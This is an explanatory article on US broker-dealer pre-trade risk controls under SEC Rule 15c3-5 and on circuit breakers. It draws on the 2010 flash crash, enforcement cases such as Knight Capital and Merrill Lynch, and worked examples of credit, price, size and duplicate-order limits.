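# Pre-trade risk controls and circuit breakers as a regulated substitute for human review

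## Why trading orders are executed without human review

Securities markets execute a large share of their orders without human review, meaning that no person with the power to refuse an order examines it before it takes effect. Automatic limits replace this review. Pre-trade controls are checks that an order must pass before it goes to a market. Circuit breakers halt trading, in one security or in all of them, when prices move by a set amount. This arrangement developed over roughly two decades, as computers began to carry orders to the market and later to generate them.

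### The path of an order

A hedge fund that wants to buy 300 shares cannot send the order to an exchange in its own name, because US law restricts exchange membership to broker-dealers, registered firms that trade securities for customers or for themselves. Instead, a person or an algorithm, a program that determines what to trade and when, sends the order to a broker-dealer. The broker-dealer passes it to the exchange under its own market participant identifier, a code that identifies which member is trading. The exchange's matching engine pairs the order with an offer to sell, or holds it until one arrives, and a report of the trade returns by the same route.

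Some orders go instead to an alternative trading system, a venue that matches buyers with sellers but is not an exchange. Most of its subscribers are broker-dealers, though they don't have to be. Market access is the ability to send orders directly to an exchange or an alternative trading system. In January 2010, when it proposed a rule on market access, the US securities regulator, the SEC (2010), estimated that about 1,300 broker-dealers had it.

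When the SEC (2010) adopted the final version of Rule 15c3-5 in November, it restated that a broker-dealer is legally responsible for all trading under its identifier, whether an order comes from its own traders, a customer's traders or a customer's software.

### What the person did

SIFMA (2009), a trade association of securities firms, banks and asset managers, described electronic trading arrangements to the SEC. In the simplest one, a client's order reached the broker by computer and the broker's traders then handled it by hand. Between 1989 and 2004, the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) and the NASD, a self-regulatory body that later became FINRA, told their members what controls to keep over customers' electronic orders. The SEC collected this guidance in an appendix to its proposal. The guidance is a good description of the work that still had to be done when traders no longer handled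 orders by hand, and its items fall under four functions.

One purpose of reviewing orders is to catch slips. In 1992 the NYSE told members to validate the accuracy of electronic orders, and in 2002 it told them to watch for duplicates as well. The best-known slip of the period happened in Tokyo in December 2005, when a trader at Mizuho Securities meant to sell one share at 610,000 yen but entered an order to sell 610,000 shares at one yen. Exchange rules did not allow a cancellation. The Associated Press put the loss at $225 million or more; Lime Brokerage, a broker for automated traders, put it at $350 million in a letter to the SEC. A person typed that order, so human handling does not prevent errors without a second check. The SEC argued that a program comparing the order with the quoted price would have stopped it.

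A human reviewer also limits losses by knowing what a customer can afford. Brokers historically had to check that a customer had the buying power for an order before it reached the market, as Lime Brokerage reminded the SEC. In 2009, Southwest Securities announced a quarterly loss of $6.3 million after weak controls allowed another broker, trading through it, to run far past its credit limits. The exchange sent alerts during the day, but Southwest could not respond in time, and the trading continued until the day ended.

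It is harder to write rules for judging the purpose of an order. In 1998 the NASD told members to look out for potentially manipulative activity by customers with electronic access. But an order to sell 500 shares looks the same whether the customer needs cash or wants to push the price down to profit elsewhere. A trader who knows the customer and remembers the morning's orders might tell the difference. The SEC's rule leaves this judgement out of the pre-trade checks. It requires that surveillance staff receive reports of executed trades immediately, but allows them to look for fraud and manipulation later.

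Finally, a trader who passes on an order is an identifiable employee who takes responsibility for it. A program can't take responsibility, so somebody who never saw the order has to. The NYSE told members in 1989 that they could relay customers' orders electronically but had to meet every regulatory requirement attached to those orders. In 1992 it added that a customer could set up the controls, but the member would be responsible for them.

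Any automatic limit can be judged by these four functions, and a limit that performs one well may not perform another at all. Catching slips and limiting losses mostly involve comparing numbers, but judging an order's purpose mostly does not, and responsibility is not a check.

### How the person left the path

SIFMA attributed the change to customers' demand for faster execution and lower costs. Confidentiality also mattered, since a fund with a profitable strategy would rather not show its orders to a broker's staff. Under direct market access, the customer's orders pass through the broker-dealer's systems with, in SIFMA's words, "little or no human intervention", though the broker's software can still reject an order. Under sponsored access, the orders bypass the broker-dealer's systems and go to the exchange under the broker-dealer's identifier, sometimes through a technology vendor.

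"Naked" or unfiltered access was sponsored access without any pre-trade controls. The order went from the customer's machine to the exchange, and the broker-dealer whose identifier it carried might not know about it. Direct market access had already removed human review but kept the pre-trade controls. Naked access removed those controls too, although the broker's legal responsibility did not change.

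A widely reported estimate from the research firm Aite Group put naked access at 38 percent of average daily volume in US stocks. The figure is uncertain, since Lime later quoted a range of 10 to 38 percent, but even 10 percent would be a substantial share of the market.

SIFMA thought sponsored access already had a natural discipline, because brokers accepted responsibility for the clients they sponsored, and most vetted those clients and bound them by contract. It also conceded the central weakness, that a broker cannot block orders sent straight to the exchange and can only monitor trades after execution. Lime Brokerage (2009), which served automated traders and so had a stake in the outcome, considered oversight by contract the biggest problem with the practice, because customers performed the broker's compliance checks on themselves.

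Competition is a good reason to side with Lime here. In *Testimony Concerning the Severe Market Disruption on May 6, 2010*, SEC chair Mary Schapiro (2010) pointed out that high-frequency trading firms streamline their code because every check and filter slows it down. A broker that insists on filtering therefore risks losing these firms to one that does not. The SEC raised the same worry, that brokers might compete on price by skimping on risk controls.

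Rule 15c3-5 ended naked access by requiring pre-trade controls on every order, but it did not restore human review.

### 120,000 orders in two minutes

The SEC used the same hypothetical in the proposal and the final rule. A malfunctioning algorithm sends the same kind of order 1,000 times a second. The orders average 300 shares at $20, and nobody detects the problem for two minutes.

1,000 orders per second × 120 seconds = 120,000 orders

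120,000 orders × 300 shares × $20 = $720 million

The result is the value of the orders entered, not the loss, since many of them might never find a counterparty and a firm can resell what it bought by mistake. The rate is also on the high side. The SEC cited Lime Brokerage's letter for it, but Lime wrote there of hundreds of orders a second and based its example on 100. At 100 orders a second, the same malfunction produces 12,000 orders worth $72 million, still more than ten times what Southwest Securities lost.

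The two minutes in the SEC's example, which are the delay before anyone notices a problem, matter more than the order rate. Lime estimated that a broker who already knew something was wrong would need at least two more minutes to find the order on a Nasdaq website and cancel it, and considered five minutes more realistic. At the SEC's rate, five minutes comes to 300,000 orders and $1.8 billion. Even an alert person would have needed that long with the tools Nasdaq then provided.

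Reviewing orders before they go out would be slower still. If a reviewer needed five seconds for each order, a single algorithm sending 1,000 orders a second would require 5,000 reviewers. Every order would also arrive five seconds late at exchanges that, by 2010, could respond in less than a millisecond, making any strategy that depends on speed unworkable.

The 5,000 reviewers would also see little wrong, because each order in the SEC's example is worth an unremarkable $6,000 and a sensible person would approve it. The fault is the repetition, which shows up only in the total. An aggregate limit, a ceiling on the total of many outputs, stops the run at a sum the firm has chosen. For this particular failure, it is both better and cheaper than human review.

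Speeds have risen a good deal since. Lime's product page, *Trade Execution*, lists a gateway that can handle more than a million messages a second, with a delay of a few microseconds and the Rule 15c3-5 check built in. Those are the vendor's figures, but they suggest that checking an order now adds only millionths of a second, so speed is largely gone as an excuse for naked access, in which orders skip the broker's checks. In 2013 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, wrote in its *Concept Release on Risk Controls and System Safeguards for Automated Trading Environments* that safeguards built on human judgement and human speed had suited manual and floor trading but needed re-evaluation for automated markets.

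### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Less than four months after the SEC's proposal, US share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the account by CFTC and SEC staff. At 2:32 p.m. Eastern time, a mutual fund group began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts (futures on the S&P 500 share index) worth about $4.1 billion. It used an algorithm that aimed to make up 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, so it would sell faster as volume rose.

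There were not enough buyers for the contracts the fund wanted to sell. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the traders who normally stand between buyers and sellers during the day never held more than 6,000 contracts net among them, less than a tenth of the amount the fund was selling. By 2:45:28, the buy orders waiting in the E-mini market had fallen to under 1 percent of their level at the start of the day. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then paused trading in the contract for five seconds, and prices steadied when trading resumed.

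Many individual stocks went on falling. The Dow Jones Industrial Average was down 1.5 percent at 2:00 p.m. and 9.16 percent at 2:47, and closed down 3.2 percent. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities were executed at prices at least 60 percent away from their 2:40 levels. One stock that opened above $40 traded at a penny. The likely cause was stub quotes, which are placeholder bids that market makers post without expecting anyone to reach them. When the real bids ran out, market orders, which accept any price, were filled at the placeholder prices.

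Schapiro told Congress that human involvement would probably have prevented the penny trades, which is easy to believe. The same claim about the whole crash would be much weaker, and she did not make it. She noted that in October 1987 US stocks fell 22.6 percent in one day on a market dominated by a single manual exchange. The fund behind the big futures sale meant to sell every contract, so a filter for typing errors would have had little reason to reject any of its orders. No person or system was there to notice that the market could not absorb them.

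The crash spurred work on both circuit breakers and pre-trade risk controls. On 10 May Schapiro met the heads of six exchanges and FINRA, and they agreed on a framework for stronger circuit breakers. Halts for individual stocks were in operation by mid-June. In November the SEC cited the crash among its reasons for adopting the market access rule.

### At the firm, at the exchange, across the market

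A broker-dealer can base a customer's limits on the customer's credit, usual trading pattern and orders sent through that broker to all venues. These limits can stop an order before it reaches any market, but they can't take into account what the rest of the market is doing.

An exchange does not know a customer's finances or the customer's orders elsewhere, but unlike a broker-dealer, it sees orders from all its members in a given stock. It can also reject a wild price or halt trading. Several firms told the SEC that exchanges were therefore the better place to catch erroneous orders. The SEC let exchanges add their own checks but kept the primary duty on broker-dealers. Some overlap is useful. On 16 June 2010, for example, an order entry error that no broker's check had stopped moved the price of Washington Post Company shares far enough to trigger one of the new single-stock circuit breakers.

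Orders can avoid a limit at one exchange by going to another. The NYSE handled 79.1 percent of the trading in its listed stocks in 2005 but only 25.1 percent in 2009. On 6 May 2010 it slowed trading in falling stocks so that its market makers could look for buyers, and orders moved to venues that were still executing automatically. Schapiro reported disagreement over whether the slowdown helped or hurt. A market-wide circuit breaker prevents this rerouting because it applies to every stock and options venue and the related futures markets at once. The one in place on 6 May was not triggered. Its lowest threshold was a 10 percent fall in the Dow, and after 2:30 p.m. even a fall of that size would not have halted trading.

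## Building the checks an order must pass

The broker-dealer is the last firm that can stop an order before it reaches a market, and Rule 15c3-5 specifies what the firm must check. Paragraph (a) defines who has to comply, (b) sets out the general duty, (c) lists the checks, and (d) determines who controls them. Paragraph (e) requires an annual review and a certificate from the chief executive.

The definition in paragraph (a) covers a firm's trading for itself as well as for customers, and traditional brokerage as well as sponsored access. The SEC rejected some commenters' requests to limit the rule to unfiltered access, where the danger was greatest, because a firm can breach a capital limit or send a faulty order under any of these arrangements. Under the SEC's original proposal, orders from an alternative trading system's subscribers that are not broker-dealers would have reached the market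 without passing through any broker's checks. The final rule requires the system's operator to check these orders, which brought in about 80 more firms, for a total of roughly 1,375. If an order passes through several brokers, only the one with market access has to comply.

Market makers' quotes also count as orders, according to the SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), staff answers that guide firms but are not rules. Futures contracts fall outside the rule.

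Under paragraph (b), a firm must have controls "reasonably designed" to manage the risks of market access, and must keep a written description of them. The rule doesn't set a maximum order size or limit how far an order's price can be from the market price. A broker for individual investors can therefore set up its checks differently from a broker for high-frequency traders. But a firm can't be sure in advance that its settings are good enough. Deutsche Bank, for example, worried that the SEC might find a firm in violation for not tuning its thresholds finely enough.

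### Financial checks

Paragraph (c)(1) protects the broker-dealer's own money. The first check compares each order with a credit threshold for the customer or, when the firm trades for itself, a capital threshold for the firm. The firm sets the threshold in advance, based on what it knows about the customer's finances and trading. The system must reject any order that would take the total past the threshold. The threshold applies to the customer's orders in aggregate, so the customer can't avoid it by spreading them over ten stocks. Firms can add narrower thresholds for one stock or industry where that makes sense.

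The SEC insisted that the total include orders as they are entered, before they are filled, though it lets firms discount those that are unlikely to execute. Goldman Sachs had suggested counting only executed trades, then blocking new orders and canceling open ones once those trades passed the limit. But by then the customer would already be over the limit, and a fast program might have thousands more orders waiting at the exchange.

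The second financial check is for mistakes. The system must reject orders whose price or size is outside the firm's limits, and orders that appear to be duplicates. It can apply the price and size limits to each order or to all the orders sent "over a short period of time". The second option is meant to catch malfunctioning algorithms.

Duplicate orders are hard to define. The NYSE asked the SEC either to drop the requirement to check for them or to confirm that firms could take a customer's usual activity into account, and SIFMA warned that firms would reject orders that were not duplicates. The SEC kept the requirement but left the settings to firms. It expects firms to set the check more loosely for a high-frequency trader than for an individual investor at a retail broker. That is sensible, but it makes the check weaker for high-frequency traders, who can repeat an error more quickly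 than other customers.

### Regulatory checks

Paragraph (c)(2) concerns legal requirements, and the SEC stressed that the paragraph added no new ones. Firms already had to obey trading halts, for example. The rule adds a duty to have systems that can enforce such requirements at the speed of automated trading. The pre-trade checks cover requirements that a firm can meet only before it sends an order.

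The system needs an up-to-date list of halted stocks and a record of which securities the firm and each customer may not trade. For instance, a broker-dealer that is not qualified to trade options must have a system that blocks every option order, whether for a customer or for itself.

Short sales take more work to check. A short seller sells borrowed shares and hopes to buy them back at a lower price. Regulation SHO, the SEC's set of rules on short selling, requires a broker-dealer to mark each sale to show whether it is short. Before a short sale, the firm must also have borrowed the shares, have arranged to borrow them, or have reasonable grounds to believe it can borrow them in time for delivery. This is called the "locate" requirement. A program can confirm that an order has a locate attached, but this checks only the paperwork, and somebody must already have looked for the shares.

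Another check allows only people and accounts approved by the broker-dealer to use the systems that reach the market. The SEC expects firms to vet these users, verify their identity and keep the equipment physically secure.

### Why the checks are automatic and come first

The SEC required firms to check orders before sending them mainly because a faulty algorithm can quickly run up exposure before anybody notices. The rule's wording also implies this requirement, since a firm can only "prevent the entry" of an order by rejecting it before it leaves.

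Cancelling trades afterwards is a poor substitute for checking orders before they execute. On 30 September 2008, a market participant sent many erroneous orders to an exchange, Google's shares fell by as much as 93 percent, and numerous trades were cancelled. The SEC argued that an efficient market depends on certainty that a trade will stand, and cancellations remove that certainty for the people on the other side, who may have done nothing wrong.

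Some firms looked for a compromise, such as "chase and cancel", in which a firm lets the offending order go to the exchange and immediately sends a cancellation. Another technique scrambles the order so that the exchange can't process it. SEC staff ruled out both in 2014 because a chased order might execute before the cancellation arrives, and scrambled orders could disrupt the exchange's systems.

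Staff accept manual checks only when a floor broker takes an order by telephone, writes it on a paper ticket and trades it by hand. If anyone enters the order into a trading system to complete the trade, automated checks apply from that point.

People still have work to do after the trade, when surveillance staff receive immediate execution reports. The SEC expects the firm to be able to tell which customer each report belongs to. The reports help staff investigate or stop suspicious trading, and they give the firm a more definite figure for its exposure than an estimate based on open orders. Staff look for practices such as wash sales, in which someone trades with themselves to create an appearance of activity, and marking the close, which means trading near the end of the day to move the closing price. Both usually take several trades to recognise.

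### Three orders through the sequence

The whole sequence fits into a few lines of pseudocode. The numbers are only examples, since the SEC left the settings to each firm.

```
for each order about to leave for a market:
    if the sender is not authorised                  -> reject
    if the stock is halted                           -> reject
    if the firm or customer may not trade it         -> reject
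    if it is a short sale and lacks a mark or locate -> reject
    if the price is over 10% away from the quote     -> reject
    if the size is over 10,000 shares                -> reject
    if it matches an order sent in the last second   -> reject
    if exposure + order value > credit threshold     -> reject

    exposure = exposure + order value
    send the order

for each report of an executed trade:
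    pass it to surveillance staff at once
```

Suppose an authorised customer with a credit threshold of $100,000 wants to buy a stock that trades at $2 and is neither halted nor restricted. The customer has no other orders or positions that day. The first order is a normal purchase of 2,000 shares at $2. The second is the SEC's example of a typing error, in which a trader enters the same purchase as 2 shares at $2,000. The third repeats the first order half a second later. A real system would stop at the first rejection, but the table gives the result of each check separately.

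| Check | Normal: 2,000 at $2 | Transposed: 2 at $2,000 | Duplicate: 2,000 at $2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price within 10% of the quote | Pass | **Reject** | Pass |
| No more than 10,000 shares | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| No match in the last second | Pass | Pass | **Reject** |
| Exposure within $100,000 | Pass ($4,000) | Pass ($8,000) | Pass ($8,000) |

The normal order passes everything and adds $4,000 to the customer's exposure.

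The transposed order fails only the price check. Swapping the two numbers leaves the order's value at $4,000, so the credit threshold doesn't catch the error, and two shares is well within the size limit. This slip would usually do little damage, because a buyer who bids $2,000 for a stock on offer at $2 normally pays about $2 and ends up with two shares instead of 2,000.

The opposite slip is much worse. Someone who means to sell 2 shares at $2,000 but enters 2,000 shares at $2 is offering $4 million of stock for $4,000. If the system values orders by multiplying size by price, it again records only $4,000 of exposure. Mizuho made this mistake in Tokyo, swapping the price and the number of shares. The price check catches the swap in either direction.

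The duplicate fails only the check for matching orders. Nothing in the order shows whether a program repeated itself or the customer wanted 4,000 shares. A false alarm does little harm to an individual investor, who can send the order again a second later, but a trader whose strategy depends on milliseconds may lose the trade.

The credit threshold is especially useful when a malfunctioning algorithm sends 1,000 orders a second, each worth $6,000. If the orders vary slightly in size or price, they get past the check for duplicates. But the first sixteen bring the exposure to $96,000, and the system rejects the seventeenth because it would exceed the threshold, less than a fiftieth of a second after the fault began. For this to work, the program must add each order to the exposure before it handles the next one. Otherwise a burst of orders could all pass against the same outdated total.

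### Where the check must sit

The same check can catch or miss an error, depending on where it runs in the firm's systems. A program called a router often splits a customer's large "parent" order into smaller "child" orders and sends them to whichever venues have shares available. A check that runs before the router covers only parent orders.

A customer might order 10,000 shares, which the router should buy through 100 child orders of 100 shares each. If a fault makes the router keep sending child orders after the hundredth, the check won't stop them, because it approved only the original order and the child orders never pass through it. The router could buy a million shares this way.

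Moving the check to the router's exit helps only if the check keeps a running total, because each order for 100 shares looks ordinary on its own. The firm has to add the shares already bought to those in open orders, and stop the router before the sum exceeds the size of the parent order. Counting every child order sent would be too strict, because a router may properly send a new one when an earlier one goes unfilled.

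*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) is an SEC enforcement order against a broker-dealer whose router had flooded the market with unintended orders. The SEC gave this comparison as an example of what was missing. Knight had checks in three systems ahead of the router, but the SEC still found a violation because the firm lacked adequate controls "at a point immediately prior to the submission of orders to the market".

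The regulatory checks belong in the same place. Many of Knight's unintended orders were short sales, and the firm had neither marked them as short nor located shares to borrow. No customer had asked for those sales, so even perfect checks on customers' orders would have missed them.

However, a check at the exit can also miss an error in the parent order. If the customer types 1,000,000 shares instead of 10,000, the router still splits the order into the usual pieces of 100. Each piece is a normal size, and the running total matches the mistaken parent order. A size check before the router would catch this, and so might the customer's credit threshold. The SEC said it does not require several layers of checks on any order, but a firm that splits orders has good reason to check both before and after the router.

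The SEC made a similar distinction for exchanges' own routers. When another venue displays a better price, an exchange may forward an order there through a routing broker. The SEC exempted these brokers from most of the rule, since the order has just been through a broker-dealer's checks. They must still run the checks on price, size and duplicates, so that forwarding the order does not add risk. The exemption is tied to Rule 611, which is meant to stop venues from trading at a worse price than one displayed elsewhere. The SEC (2026) has proposed rescinding Rule 611 and amending Rule 15c3-5 at the same time. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) describes the changes to Rule 15c3-5 as conforming amendments.

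### Who may control the checks

Paragraph (d) puts the checks under the broker-dealer's "direct and exclusive control". In practice, the firm's staff must be able to watch the checks operate in real time, and nobody else may have the power to adjust them. If a customer reaches its credit limit during the trading day, only the broker-dealer can decide to raise it.

The SEC mainly wanted to stop customers from running the checks on their own orders, a practice Lime had criticised. Customers have a conflict of interest because they gain from trading faster and in larger amounts, while the broker-dealer bears the immediate financial risk if something goes wrong.

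The Managed Funds Association, which represents hedge funds, reasonably objected that customers' technology could be just as effective as a broker's. It also worried that slow checks on customers' orders would give the broker's own traders an advantage. As a compromise, Lime Brokerage suggested that the broker buy the customer's system and disable the customer's control over it.

The SEC rejected both ideas. A broker-dealer may not rely on technology designed, built or maintained by the customer or its affiliates. That rules out Lime's proposal, even though the customer would no longer have controlled the settings. Whoever writes a check decides what it measures and what it ignores, and a buyer could easily overlook an omission that suits the customer. Customers may still run stricter checks of their own, but the broker-dealer can't count them towards its duty.

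A broker-dealer may buy its risk control system from an independent vendor, which can be an exchange, another broker-dealer or a technology company. The vendor may design and maintain the system and house it on its own premises. It may change a setting only when the broker-dealer specifically instructs it to make that change, not under a standing instruction.

A vendor with no ownership link to the customer still fails the independence test if the two have a business relationship that could interfere with the quality of the checks. The broker-dealer must look into this itself, because the customer's assurance is not enough. SEC staff suggested reviewing public information about ownership and business ties, following up on anything suspicious, and asking both the vendor and the customer to certify their independence. The broker-dealer also can't rely solely on a vendor's assurance that its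 product works, even when the vendor is an exchange.

The checks may run on a computer at the customer's office, though staff warned that this complicates compliance. The firm would have to assess the system's security rigorously and keep monitoring it. Even when a broker-dealer gives market access to a sister company, it can't let that company control the financial checks.

The SEC estimated that building a system from scratch would take one and a half people three months and cost about $270,000, including equipment. Upgrading an existing one would cost about $40,000. A vendor might charge up to $4,000 a month for each trading venue. Commenters thought these figures were far too low and gave estimates ranging from $500,000 to more than $2 million a year. The SEC kept its average estimate of $51,000 per firm because it assumed that 95 percent of firms needed only an upgrade. It accepted that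 some firms would pay what the commenters predicted.

The rule has one narrow exception to exclusive control. Sometimes the customer is a registered broker-dealer with its own customers, and the firm with market access may see their trades only combined in one account. The firm then can't tell those customers apart, so it can't detect a wash sale between two of them. The rule therefore allows the firm to assign specific regulatory checks to the other broker-dealer, if that broker-dealer has better access to the final customer and can perform them more effectively. These include surveillance for manipulation and checks on restricted securities and on whether an investment suits the customer.

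To use the exception, the firm with market access must first investigate the other broker-dealer, sign a written contract that names each check, and keep reviewing how well the other firm performs. The exception does not cover the financial checks, according to *A Return to Modesty*, a guide to the rule by the law firm WilmerHale. SEC staff added that it does not apply when the other broker-dealer is trading for its own account, an arrangement that would again let a firm police itself. The firm with market access remains responsible if the other firm fails to perform the checks.

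### Why exchanges do not run the checks instead

Some brokers, including Goldman Sachs, JP Morgan and Pershing, thought exchanges were better placed to catch erroneous orders and to check for trading halts and special order types. Supporters added that checks run by exchanges would treat every order on an exchange alike. Newedge, another broker, thought they would also share the burden more fairly among those who profit from trading.

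The SEC accepted that exchanges' checks were useful. A broker-dealer can use an exchange's tools to comply with the rule if it controls the settings and has verified that the tools work. But the SEC left the duty with the broker-dealer, because the broker-dealer is responsible for the trading under its identifier.

This argument is about responsibility and does not really address the claim that exchanges would do some of the checks better. The brokers had a reasonable case on trading halts, because an exchange will not execute an order in a halted stock anyway. The broker's check adds little beyond keeping the order out of the exchange's systems.

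The SEC's position is much stronger for credit thresholds, because an exchange does not see a customer's orders elsewhere. If five exchanges each allowed a customer the full $1 million that its broker considers safe, the customer could run up $5 million without breaching any limit. SEC staff therefore require a broker-dealer to coordinate the separate tools it uses at several exchanges, and only the broker-dealer can do so.

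## Setting the limits

A broker-dealer has to set the numerical limit for every check itself, because Rule 15c3-5 doesn't specify any. SEC staff wrote in 2014 that choosing a dollar amount for a credit threshold takes "reasonable business judgment". The firm should be able to show why it picked that amount, how the amount meaningfully limits its exposure, and how it keeps checking that the amount is still appropriate.

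A useful threshold is above the customer's normal trading and below what the customer can pay for. A fund that rarely buys more than $600,000 of stock in a day, and could pay for $2 million, might get a limit of $1 million. The same limit would do little to protect the broker from a customer with $50,000 in the bank.

Staff expect the firm to consider the customer's trading in every market, including futures and swaps, when it sets the threshold. Once the threshold is set, only orders for securities sent to exchanges and alternative trading systems have to count against it. A customer with a $5 million limit can therefore lose heavily on futures in the morning and still have the full $5 million for stocks in the afternoon, unless somebody lowers the limit. If the customer is another broker-dealer, the threshold covers that firm as a whole and not each of its clients.

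### Counting orders that have not executed

Exposure includes open orders, because a fast program can have far more on order than it has bought. But some strategies place many orders and execute few of them, so counting every order in full would badly overstate what a customer using one is likely to owe. The SEC therefore allows a firm to discount open orders if a reasonable model supports the discount and the firm keeps checking the model's accuracy.

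The SEC doesn't prescribe a formula. A simple one is:

exposure = positions held + sum of (value of each open order × its chance of execution)

Suppose a customer with a $1,000,000 limit holds $300,000 of stock and wants to place 100 buy orders of $50,000 each. If the firm counts them in full, the first fourteen bring the exposure to exactly $1,000,000 and the system rejects the fifteenth. But if the firm's model gives each order a 10 percent chance of execution, all 100 pass:

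$300,000 + 100 × $50,000 × 0.10 = $800,000

The customer's actual position depends on how many of those orders find a seller.

| Open orders that execute | Exposure by the formula | Actual position |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $800,000 | $800,000 |
| 40% | $800,000 | $2,300,000 |
| 100% | $800,000 | $5,300,000 |

Even a correct model leaves some risk, because 10 percent is only an average. If the orders execute independently, fifteen or more will execute about 7 percent of the time, which takes the customer over the limit.

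The bigger problem is that orders often don't execute independently. A buy order waiting below the market price executes when the price falls to it, so a sharp fall can execute most of the customer's orders at once, while the shares the customer already holds lose value. A model based on quiet days will not account for this.

Recalculating the exposure after each trade offers only limited protection. After the fifth execution, the formula gives $1,025,000 and the system starts rejecting new orders, but the other 95 are already at the exchange, and the firm can only try to cancel them before they execute. Counting executed trades alone has this weakness, and a generous discount brings much of it back.

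A cautious firm could assume at least a 25 percent chance of execution, even if its model estimates a lower one. This customer could then have 56 orders open instead of 140. The SEC also suggests early warnings as exposure nears the limit. An alert set at 80 percent of the limit would have gone off here before any order executed.

The example has only purchases. When a customer also sells, the firm has to decide whether sales cancel out purchases. According to the SEC enforcement order *In the Matter of Morgan Stanley & Co. LLC* (2014), Morgan Stanley's electronic trading desk based its daily limits on the number of shares traded, on purchases minus sales, and on purchases plus sales. A limit on purchases plus sales is useful against a faulty program that repeatedly buys and sells the same stock, because the program can lose money on every round trip while its purchases minus sales stay near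 zero.

### Dividing one limit among five venues

The formula needs one running total, which a firm may not have if it relies on separate tools at each venue. The SEC allows such a firm to divide a customer's limit among the venues. If a customer has a $1,000,000 limit and access to five venues, the firm can set a limit of $200,000 at each. This keeps the total within $1,000,000 even though the tools don't share data.

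The drawback is that the firm can't use a customer's unused credit at one venue to raise its limit at another, because each venue's tool has to work as if the customer had used its full limit at the other four. Suppose the customer wants $600,000 of a stock, and one exchange has all the shares on offer. The tool there accepts $200,000 and rejects the other $400,000, although $800,000 of the customer's credit is unused.

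The waste is smaller for customers who spread their orders, but still large. A customer that sends 60 percent of its orders by value to one exchange, and 10 percent to each of the others, reaches the $200,000 limit at the main exchange after about $333,000 of orders in total. The customer then cannot use the remaining two thirds of its credit to buy anything there.

Limits of $600,000 at the main exchange and $100,000 at each of the others would suit this customer better and still add up to $1,000,000. They would work poorly on a day when the best prices were away from the main exchange. A shared running total avoids this problem, but each order must then be checked against it before being sent, which adds delay and makes trading at all five venues depend on one system.

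### Price and size

A price check compares an order with a reference price, normally the current quote, so firms need a substitute when there is no quote. In its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), the self-regulatory body FINRA describes what its examiners find at broker-dealers and the practices it considers effective. In the chapter *Market Access Rule*, FINRA mentions the last sale and the previous day's closing price as alternatives. It also advises adjusting the checks for events such as corporate actions. For instance, if a company splits each share into ten, a $600 stock opens at about $60, and an unadjusted check against the previous close would reject orders near the new price.

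The exchange's rules can guide a firm in setting how far from the quote an order may be. Exchanges can cancel "clearly erroneous" trades, and their guidelines set how far from the reference price a trade must be to qualify. FindKnowDo's *Broker-Dealer Settles Nasdaq Texas Charges for Market-Access Control Failures* describes a firm that allowed orders up to 5 percent away for stocks above $50, while the exchange's guideline was 3 percent. An order 4 percent away could pass the firm's check and execute, and the exchange could then cancel the trade. The firm gave no reasonable explanation for the gap. Its predecessor had also failed to apply the price check to orders that clients amended electronically, so a client could enter a reasonable price and then change it to one far from the quote.

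Limits on order size are often based on the stock's average daily volume. The same firm allowed a single order of up to 500 percent of the 20-day average and later cut this to 30 percent. For a stock that trades a million shares a day, the limit would fall from 5 million shares to 300,000. FX News Group's *Nasdaq Texas fines TD Securities (USA) LLC for alleged rule violations* appears to cover the same $85,000 settlement. It identifies the firm as TD Securities (USA), the successor to Cowen, and dates the failures from November 2021 to April 2026.

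Firms need to combine a limit based on the stock's trading volume with one based on the customer's history. Using the lower of the two protects against orders that are too big for the stock and orders that are unusual for the customer. If a customer's largest usual order is 20,000 shares, the firm might set the limit at 40,000, well below the 300,000 that volume alone would allow. In a stock that trades only 79,000 shares a day, 30 percent of volume is 23,700 shares, so the volume limit would apply instead.

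Daily volume can still be misleading, because an order's harm depends on how fast it reaches the market. Bats, NYSE and Nasdaq's *Six Exchanges Collectively Fine Merrill Lynch $3 Million* (2016) describes a Merrill Lynch trader who entered a market order to sell 400,000 shares of the oil company Anadarko with less than a minute left in the trading day. Worried that part of the order was stuck, the trader sent another for 150,000 shares using an aggressive algorithm. The price fell from $90.24 to one cent. The exchanges cancelled every trade at or below $87.56, about 3 percent under the starting price.

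The first order was about 12 percent of the stock's average daily volume, and the two together were about 16 percent, so both would have passed a 30 percent limit. But 12 percent of a day's volume is about 47 minutes of average trading. A price check would not have helped with the first order either, because it was a market order, which has no stated price.

SEC Actions' *Merrill Lynch Settles SEC Market Access Charges* gives two more examples. A Merrill trader sent a customer's order for 200,000 shares of Tyco to the market all at once, although the customer had asked for it to be spread over the day, and the price rose 4 percent in under two seconds. An order to sell 381,020 shares of Qualys went out through the wrong algorithm, and the price fell by more than 99 percent. The Tyco order was the size the customer wanted, so any limit based on size alone that allowed the intended order would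 also have allowed the mistaken one. Orders that execute immediately therefore need a lower limit.

FINRA expects firms to consider how many shares are available and how long the market takes to replenish them. It also recommends measuring a large order's effect on the price from the time the first of its smaller "child" orders is sent. Suppose a stock starts at $50 and each of 20 child orders pushes the price down by half a percent. Every order is close to the latest quote, but by the end the price is near $45. Comparing the price with the original $50 would reveal the full drop.

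### False rejections and missed errors

No limit catches every mistake and passes every genuine order. For example, a customer might send 1,000 genuine orders: 500 for 1,000 shares, 300 for 5,000, 180 for 20,000 and 20 for 60,000. The limit is meant to catch an extra zero, which turns an order for 1,000 shares into one for 10,000 and is equally likely on any order.

| Size limit (shares) | Genuine orders rejected, per 1,000 | Extra-zero mistakes that pass |
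|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 200 | 0% |
| 40,000 | 20 | 50% |
| 100,000 | 0 | 80% |
| 500,000 | 0 | 98% |

The strictest limit catches every mistake but rejects a fifth of the customer's business. A limit of 40,000 shares lets half the mistakes through, but each of these is an order for only 10,000 shares, smaller than many the customer sends on purpose. The percentage of mistakes that pass therefore makes this limit look worse than it is.

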